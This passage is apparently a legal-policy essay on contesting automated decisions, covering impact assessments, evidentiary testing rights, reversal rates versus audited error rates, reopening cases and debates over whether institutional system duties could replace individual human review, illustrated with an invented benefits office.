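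Algorithmic impact assessments can produce "multi-layered explanations". IFOW's *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, a summary on the British research institute's website, lists the layers as general information about the algorithm, explanations of how it treats groups, and a legal justification of the individual decision. According to FPF's *Award-Winning Papers*, regulators and auditors would also get explanations, with a breadth and technical depth suited to them.

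In the benefits office, the general layer would describe the points and the threshold. The group layer might state that the tax register lags behind when people change jobs, so the system often marks their income as a mismatch. The last layer would explain why the law allows a refusal on that evidence. The group layer is probably the most useful to the claimant, because he could not tell from his own file that he belonged to a group the system handles badly. A reviewer who had read the same assessment would know to check the date of the register entry.

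This works only if the office has found the problem. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) warns that impact assessments may do too little to help people contest harms if the assessments default to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics. An office that never tested its system on people who had changed jobs could write all three layers and still leave out the fact this claimant needs. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that DPIAs have shortcomings and suggest a model assessment for controllers to follow. The common EU template now under negotiation could require the group tests.

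Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, doubt that explanations to individuals can do much. Explaining a rule means stating what it is, while justifying it means defending why it is that way. They argue that organisations should justify their design choices to regulators that have the information, resources and powers to respond. The claimant may understand that he scored 70 and still be unable to make anyone defend the 40 points. That is a good reason to send the assessment to a regulator as well as to the claimant, who needs the money now and may wait years for a regulator to act.

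### Evidentiary rights

Stewart (2026) objects on more practical grounds in *Beyond Explanation* that even with the explanation that her debts are too high for her income, a loan applicant can't check the calculation, compare her treatment with that of similar applicants or find out whether a correction would change the result. Mike (2026) similarly concludes that people need explainable AI to contest a decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, but that they also need human oversight, impact assessments and rights to challenge.

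Stewart proposes "evidentiary rights" to fill this gap. The main one would let people test the system that decided their case. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could request access to a test version and submit up to 50 altered copies of their own application. The system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking for each, without revealing how the model works.

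In Stewart's invented example, a hiring tool gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. That gives her grounds for appeal, and the employer must then justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. The benefits claimant could enter his new salary and see his score fall from 70 to 40. In both cases the person chooses which changes to test, whereas an ordinary explanation covers the factors the organisation selects.

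Stewart supports the proposal with data from 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Of the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Most of the losses among people with access were claims against online platforms that US law shields from liability. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome.

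Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a plaintiff with a strong case may win both access and the judgment. Stewart's classification also made people with good cases more likely to be counted as having access, because in borderline cases it recorded partial access for plaintiffs who could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access for those whose claims stayed general. The figures show that few people without evidence got far, but 11 cases can't show how many more would win if the law gave them access.

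The testing right would also depend on people using it. Stewart expects modest demand, noting that only about 4% of American credit users dispute an entry on their file each year, and suggests publicly funded help and standard tests that run automatically on request. Fraudsters could also use tests of fraud detection systems to learn what to avoid, so Stewart would allow only licensed representatives or similar intermediaries to test those systems. A benefits system that adds up signs of doubt about a claim might well count as fraud detection.

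An organisation could also program its system to behave better during a test than in real use, much as some car makers did to cheat on emissions tests. Stewart proposes a system duty to log any difference between test and live processing, along with unannounced tests by regulators.

### When the organisation has lost the record

A test proves little unless it uses the version of the system that made the decision. Stewart would require organisations to keep logs for three years. If an organisation had not kept the deciding version, the law would presume in the person's favour. The idea comes from litigation, where a court may assume that evidence a party failed to preserve would have harmed that party's case. So if the vendor had overwritten version 8 of its weights, the benefits office would have to pay unless it could prove in some other way that the refusal was right.

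This would give the office a reason to keep good records even if no regulator ever inspected it. Existing EU law does this only in part, since it puts the burden of proof on the controller but does not treat a missing record of processing as an infringement of anyone's rights.

The drawback is that some people would win who should have lost. Suppose the office lost a year's records, and 450 wrongly refused people and 160 rightly refused people asked for a review. If the office could not prove that any refusal was correct, it would pay all 610. Paying the 160 who don't qualify €2,000 a year each would cost €320,000 a year. The 4,050 wrongly refused people who never asked for a review would still get nothing. The law would also have to list the records it expects, since an office could otherwise claim that it had never made a missing record.

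### Why reversal rates mislead

An office can also learn about faults in its system from successful reviews. A single reversal may correct a slip, but 40 reversals in a month that all involve an outdated salary point to a problem with the tax register data. An office could require reviewers to record the reason for each reversal and send the totals to the official who approved the threshold. That official would have to investigate once a reason had come up a set number of times. The EU's Platform Work Directive includes a version of this duty by requiring a platform that infringes a worker's rights to take steps to prevent similar decisions.

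Many American health insurance plans require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Under a 2024 regulation, insurers in several public programmes must publish how often they reverse refusals on appeal, and they had to post their 2025 figures by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers had reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older people, 47% in Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace.

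The insurers have to publish percentages but not counts, so 0% may mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. The regulation also relies on customers to compare insurers, and a high rate does not itself trigger an investigation.

Even a complete count of reversals would not show how many refusals were wrong. Suppose that 10% of the people the benefits office wrongly refused ask for a review, as before, and that 2% of those it rightly refused also ask.

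| | Refused | Ask for review | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 4,500 | 450 | 315 |
| Rightly refused | 8,000 | 160 | 0 |
| All refusals | 12,500 | 610 | 315 |

Reviewers reverse 315 of the 610 refusals they review, or 52%, although only 36% of all refusals were wrong. The reversal rate overstates the error rate because people who were wrongly refused are five times as likely to ask for review, which outweighs the effect of the 135 errors that reviewers miss. In the earlier example, where 5% of the rightly refused asked for review, the reversal rate of 37% was close to the true error rate only by coincidence.

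The reversal rate can also rise because the office writes clearer letters. If they led 20% of wrongly refused people to ask for a review, 630 of 1,060 reviews would succeed and the rate would reach 59%, even though the system made the same number of mistakes. If managers judge the office by this rate, it has a reason to write vaguer letters.

Medicare Advantage shows how far the reversal rate on appeal can exceed the error rate among all refusals. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed against 7.5% of refused authorisations, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250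 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of the refused requests met the coverage rules. Using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated the insurers' mistakes about sixfold.

Staff as well as computers make these decisions, but the gap probably has the same causes as on online platforms. Stronger cases are more likely to reach appeal, and some people supply a missing document when they appeal. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body also automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds, which may make insurers more careful when they reconsider a refusal. A high reversal rate can therefore partly reflect a good review process.

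### What a random audit adds

The benefits office could estimate its error rate by drawing 400 of its 12,500 refusals at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and having staff decide them again without seeing the points. They should find about 144 wrong refusals, or 36%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 400), or about 0.047, so 19 samples in 20 would give a rate within five percentage points of the true one. At half an hour a file, the audit would take 200 hours.

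That margin covers only sampling error. If the auditors missed three in ten errors, as the office's reviewers do, they would report about 25%. The auditors would therefore have to ask claimants for evidence instead of rereading the same fields. The office would also need a sample of paid claims before it moved the threshold.

The audit can improve individual review. The office could give its reviewers the audited files without the auditors' answers and see how many errors the reviewers catch. It could also state in every refusal letter that about a third of refusals are wrong, which would probably persuade more people to ask for a review.

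Outsiders would find it harder to run this audit. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that secrecy keeps researchers and journalists from the individual-level data they need. The duty to audit therefore has to fall on the organisation or on a regulator that can demand its files.

An audit doesn't compensate anyone by itself. If the office paid the 144 people in its sample, it would still compensate fewer people than the 315 who won on review, and more than 4,000 others would get nothing. The American audit led to three recommendations, for clearer guidance, better audits by the agency that runs Medicare, and action by insurers on the causes of errors. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the agency had carried out all three by July 2025, six years after the refusals in the sample. None of them required insurers to find and repay the other patients they had wrongly refused.

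### Reopening every case with the same error

To help those people, an organisation has to go back through its old decisions. If the benefits office raises its threshold from 50 to 70 after an audit, it can search its records for the 4,200 people it refused with scores in between. About 2,700 of them qualified. Checking all 4,200 files would take 2,100 hours, about a third of the time needed to check every refusal. It could correct more than eight times as many errors as review on request.

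Finnish authorities may revoke an old decision that was based on a clear mistake, but usually do not have to. British financial law can be stricter. Under section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, when breaches are widespread, the regulator can require firms to examine past cases, work out which customers lost money and pay them.

An organisation that had to reopen thousands of files whenever it admitted an error would have a strong reason not to admit one. It might settle each complaint quietly, as the Australian department did when it accepted the tribunal's rulings without appealing, or describe the error so narrowly that few other cases matched. It is therefore safer for a regulator or tribunal that sees the complaints together to decide whether to reopen files. Files can be reopened only if the organisation still has them, which is another reason to keep them longer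 than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

### Complaints by groups

A group can often show a pattern that none of its members could see alone. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain to the authority or go to court for them. Member states may also let such bodies act without authorisation, which helps people who never learned that a computer had refused them, but the bodies cannot then claim compensation on their behalf. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, see a wider shift in privacy and AI law towards involving affected groups in how organisations govern their systems.

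Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test for such a pattern as complaints come in by comparing a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system has decided about. Suppose people who recently changed jobs make up 10% of the benefits office's claimants but 20% of those who complain, a ratio of 2. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrong decision as claimants in general, the system wrongs them at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times as often as average. On real data about mortgages and vaccine side effects, the method picked out groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data researchers had first needed.

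The figure of 1.25 is an assumption that the complaints cannot confirm. If job changers complained twice as readily as others, the same ratio would show no extra harm. A group that seldom complains, perhaps because its members don't speak the language well, could suffer many wrong refusals without standing out in the complaints. A random audit that recorded each person's group would detect that harm if the sample included enough members of the group.

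Someone also has to collect the complaints and pay for the case. In Stewart's data, government agencies obtained evidence about the system in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with a private lawyer or representing themselves obtained it in 23 of 32.

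## Could system duties replace individual review?

In the invented benefits office, raising the threshold from 50 points to 70 avoids 2,700 wrong refusals, while review on request corrects 315. Several scholars use similar comparisons to argue that the law relies too heavily on individual rights, although few would abolish individual review.

The case for replacing individual review with system duties depends on which right would be dropped. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to keep machines out of some decisions entirely. Someone who rejects opt-outs and bans can still favour a right to contest, which Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people.

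### Quality control instead of hearings

The argument is older than machine learning. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state could take away someone's welfare benefits. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied agencies that handled huge numbers of welfare and disability claims, doubted that hearings could make these agencies' decisions fair. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) traces his argument through a 1973 report and a 1974 article on "the management side of due process". A hearing helps claimants who are assertive, know the programme's rules and can present facts, or who have someone to do this for them. Few welfare claimants were in that position. In a 1965 study of several hundred people, only two of those denied aid knew enough about hearings to ask for one.

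Mashaw therefore wanted to make accuracy the agency's job. The agency would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, audit its decisions continually, and respond to recurring faults with training or extra staff. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted much of this in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). It also asked agencies to find out how far claimants' money, social status and access to help affected their results, which no single appeal can reveal, but it did not ask them to stop hearing appeals. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), in The Regulatory Review, reports that the Conference issued a new recommendation on the subject almost fifty years later.

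Mashaw (1980) later gave hearings a narrower purpose in *How Much of What Quality?*. He pointed out that disability is a matter of degree, while the decision is yes or no. Refusing someone in a coma is a far worse mistake than refusing a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and chronic back pain, whose claim could reasonably go either way. If most appeals concern close cases, either result can count as accurate, and the hearing mainly makes the outcome legitimate. Quality control should then concentrate on clear errors.

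That division of labour suits automated decisions less well. The office had made a clear error about the claimant whose old salary was still in the tax register, and he could have pointed it out in one sentence.

Later writers have mostly proposed combining system duties with individual review. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that well-designed quality control can "partially replace" the parts of an adversarial hearing that automation makes ineffective. Ho and colleagues found that internal quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals made no appreciable difference. *System Errors and Due Process* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes their view that accuracy needs outside intervention and oversight by the people affected as well as internal management.

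### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes the most direct case against human review. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that a case like hers is troubling, but he thinks it is weak evidence of what a general right to human review would do. Reviewers correct some of the machine's errors but add their own, and he expects the total number of errors to rise in many settings.

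Huq compares this with criminal sentencing. US federal judges have not had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm, since 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. The comparison is weaker for refused benefits, since a review rarely leaves the claimant worse off.

In the invented office, Huq's objection depends on how accurate the system already is. Suppose 160 people whom the office rightly refused ask for a review, as before, and reviewers wrongly pay 5% of them. Review then adds eight wrong payments and corrects 315 wrong refusals. But if the office improved its system until it wrongly refused only 100 people, ten of them would ask for a review and seven would win, while review would still add eight wrong payments. Review would then increase total errors by one, though it would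 still be worth keeping if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment.

Huq also considers limiting review to people who narrowly miss the threshold, since new facts are more likely to change their results. This would save reviewers' time, but wrong data can put someone far from the threshold. An applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's defaults may score 400 when she needs 600, but she has one of the best reasons to ask for a review.

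In place of human review, Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the tool would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. He leaves open what it must do to satisfy due process, privacy and equality. This right would help people who are refused because a threshold was badly set, and Article 22 does very little for them. It might do nothing for Taylor, because a tool can meet every industry standard and still flag the wrong person.

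### Oversight by institutions

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale object that data protection law relies on individual rights even though the harm usually comes from how systems classify groups. They note that rights to information in finance and credit have not necessarily led to effective remedies. They fear a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations they cannot use. They would put more effort into building better systems and letting regulators and civil society organisations check whole systems for accuracy and bias.

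Under Green's proposal, a government agency must justify its choice to use an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency must show that the use would not violate fundamental rights, that the decision does not need more human discretion than an algorithm allows, and that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If the agency expects people to catch the algorithm's errors, it must first test whether they can, ideally with laypeople and then with the staff who will do the job. The agency then publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

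Green's proposal is meant to hold senior officials accountable instead of front-line staff. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would ban this use of facial recognition. For tools that are not banned, the person who chose the tool would have to defend it in public before anyone used it.

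Green would keep human oversight wherever tests show that it works. His procedure is weaker once the system is running. A council that approved the office's points system might never learn that the vendor had later raised the points for a missing document from 20 to 40, unless every such change required a new approval. The procedure also depends on agencies following the law, and many have failed to meet simpler duties.

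*Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) criticises Article 22 for applying one rule to consumer finance, healthcare, public services and employment. Adams-Prassl thinks any rule that broad will be too general to apply consistently or too detailed to make sense everywhere. He notes that regulators and courts have contradicted one another even on when a decision is solely automated. He would replace the general ban with rules for each context, including a few outright bans, such as one on automatically dismissing workers. Elsewhere, people would take part at three points, which he calls before, after and above the loop. Those affected would help shape the system in advance, could challenge its decisions, and would be protected by regular reviews of its overall effects.

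*The Right to a Human Decision* considers the aims of the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". It rejects the idea that a human must always make the decision, but this leaves room for individual review, since challenging an automated decision after it is made is a form of individual review. The paper therefore disagrees mainly with the prohibition in Article 22's first paragraph, and much less with the right to contest in its third.

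### The case for keeping both

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues that people want to regulate algorithms for different reasons, and that no single kind of rule can address them all. Some worry about dignity and autonomy, others about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate, and others about consequences such as error and bias. She holds that only individual rights can fully address the concerns about dignity and legitimate reasoning. For error and bias, she favours regulating whole systems, with public authorities and companies working out the rules together.

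Kaminski also thinks that this cooperation will fail unless the public and the people affected can hold it to account. Where they can't, individual rights help make the arrangement legitimate. This matters in practice under the GDPR because controllers don't have to publish their impact assessments. A claimant who uses her rights may be the only outsider who sees how the system treated someone.

Huq disputes the argument from dignity. He argues that an official who spends a few minutes judging someone's life may humiliate her more than a machine would, and he notes that some users of a therapy chatbot say they find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. He offers these examples only as suggestive. The survey of American job seekers doesn't settle the question, because it could not show how a hurried review would feel.

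Shany argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right, and he points to its spread beyond Europe. China's 2021 data protection law lets people refuse significant decisions made solely by automated means, and an African Union convention with a similar right came into force in June 2023. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention would protect people from such decisions made without considering their views. By December 2023, it had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed.

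If individual review were a human right, it would be much harder to replace with system duties. Shany explains that human rights belong to everyone, people cannot lose them, and states must protect them against companies as well. Governments can limit most of them to protect other people or important public interests, but must justify doing so. Article 22 of the GDPR does not fully fit this model, since people can consent to a solely automated decision.

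His evidence covers what lawmakers have adopted but not whether the right works. He acknowledges that the right's content still varies, with some laws banning certain decisions and others letting people opt out or appeal. A state could therefore accept the human right and still choose among very different rules.

### What would be lost

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the US Supreme Court for focusing on the technique of fair procedure and neglecting the values behind it. Whether system duties could replace individual review likewise depends on the purpose of that review.

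**Accuracy.** System duties can reduce total errors more than individual review can, if someone acts on the results. But staff who check decisions without hearing from the people affected can miss a great deal. Since 2015, lawyers at the Los Angeles Superior Court have checked some proposed default judgments, which courts issue when the person sued does not respond. Marcus and colleagues report that more than 10% of the debt judgments in one study still had legal defects that should have prevented the judgment or reduced the sum. Another 30% had problems that required the creditor to amend or refile. Supporters of system duties can reply that the right to be heard had not helped these debtors either, because they had not used it. Marcus and colleagues conclude that courts should keep the hearing and monitor their own error rates, and that judges should question the parties more actively.

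System duties and individual review compete for money less than a reader might conclude from comparing 2,700 with 315. At half an hour a file, the invented office's 610 reviews take 305 hours a year, and a random audit of 400 refusals takes another 200. Together they take less than a tenth of the time needed to check all 12,500 refusals. Even if reviews took four times as long because claimants brought new evidence, the office would need about one full-time employee. Abolishing review would save more at an online platform that handles tens of thousands of complaints a day.

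An audit can find wrong refusals among people who never complain, which individual review cannot do, but it is less good at finding kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. In New York, the medical examiner's office used a program to interpret mixtures of DNA and refused to disclose its code. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a federal judge ordered disclosure after a defendant objected. Outside experts then found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program. Huq would answer that individuals are too erratic a safeguard and that frequent audits are more dependable. The case partly supports him, because the defendant needed a court that could order disclosure, and a reviewer inside a benefits office has no such power. But it also shows that a system duty can miss a serious fault if the organisation controls what outsiders may examine.

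A system duty cannot give an individual the chance to tell her side of the story. It can give representatives of the people affected a say in the system's design, as the Platform Work Directive does, but those representatives cannot know the facts of her case, such as a lost payslip. Huq doubts that people have a strong claim to take part for its own sake, and notes that US law lets legislatures change people's rights without hearing each of them.

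A claimant who wants to supply a missing fact may not need a human reviewer. Finnish Customs already lets its system grant requests for review, although only an official can reject them. A claimant who is asking for an exception does need a human. Huq treats one kind of exception request as a plea for mercy, to which nobody has a right. But many benefit laws tell officials to consider hardship, and a claimant who relies on such a provision is asking the office to apply the law.

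System duties can work quite well for giving people reasons. A law can require the organisation to send the data, the points and the threshold with every refusal, so that people get them without having to know they can ask. As Gillis and Simons proposed, a regulator could also make the office justify its 40 points for a missing document. Kaminski's objection still holds for the individual case. The regulator may accept the rule as reasonable in general, but the claimant's complaint is that it makes no sense in his case, because his employer had not yet issued a payslip.

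Reopening every decision that a faulty rule affected can provide more redress than individual review, but only if the organisation admits the rule was faulty. The invented office would still wrongly refuse 1,800 people after moving its threshold to 70, and an audit might reasonably conclude that the new threshold was the best available. Without review, the 126 of them who now win their cases would have to go to court or accept the loss. Supporters of replacement could offer automatic compensation, but the office would first have to identify the 1,800, and it would already have paid them if it knew who they were.

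Huq accepts that automated decisions can increase the power of governments and large companies over individuals. He doubts that scattered individuals, each under pressure, can correct the imbalance by using an individual right, and would consider breaking up the concentrations of power instead. System duties don't guarantee that an organisation's power is restrained either, as the Dutch tax administration's continued use of its blacklist showed. An individual right restrains an organisation mainly when people can use it to take their cases to a body the organisation doesn't control, such as the Federal Court in the Robodebt case.

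### Which decisions could do without it

Replacing individual review with system duties is easiest to defend if an auditor can establish the right answer and the person affected has little to add. Decisions differ a lot on both points.

| Decision | Can an auditor establish the right answer? | What the person may know | Case for replacing human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pension that starts at a fixed age | Yes, from the birth record | That the record is wrong | Strong, if she can easily correct the record |
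| An income supplement | Usually, by asking for evidence | A new job, a lost payslip | Moderate at best |
| A loan | Not for most people refused | Someone else's debt on the file | Weak while files contain errors |
| Whether two people who share a flat are a household | Often a matter of judgment | How they actually live | Weak |
| Whether a parent can care for a child | No | Much of what matters | Very weak |

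A lender can see whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. To measure its wrong refusals, it would have to lend to some applicants who scored below the cutoff of 600. A lender that doesn't do this cannot prove that its system makes review unnecessary, however carefully it audits the loans it granted.

Supporters and opponents of replacement largely agree that decisions about character or need call for human judgment. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. Green cites Reuben Binns's view that individual justice, meaning a decision that responds to a person's particular circumstances, requires human judgment when the decision involves ethics and context. In Green's own scheme, a decision can be mainly or solely algorithmic only if it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If it needs a lot of discretion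 and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. An audit can't settle whether a family's need is great enough, since two careful officials might disagree without either being wrong.

A legislature can move a decision from one of these groups to another by changing the rule. Mashaw considered sorting disability claimants by age, physical capacity, education and work experience, with a fixed answer for each combination. This would make decisions far more consistent and leave much less to argue about, but a claim could then depend on whether someone was 44 or 45. He did not think this mattered much in close cases, where either answer was acceptable, but he recognised that it conflicted with the ideal of judging each person individually. The US Social Security Administration adopted a looser grid that officials could depart from in many ways.

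Whether system duties are enough also depends on the stakes. A few uncorrected errors are tolerable in decisions about a €20 refund, but not in decisions about deportation or the loss of a home. Customers can also sometimes go elsewhere, while someone who needs a state benefit can apply to only one office.

California's exception for hiring tools lets requirements on the tool replace any appeal. By these tests, it is one of the least defensible exchanges now in law. Employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and choosing between applicants often involves judgments of character. The exception would be easier to accept if an independent auditor had to confirm that the tool works and the employer had to publish the result, but a qualified applicant whose CV the tool had misread would still have no one to report the error to.
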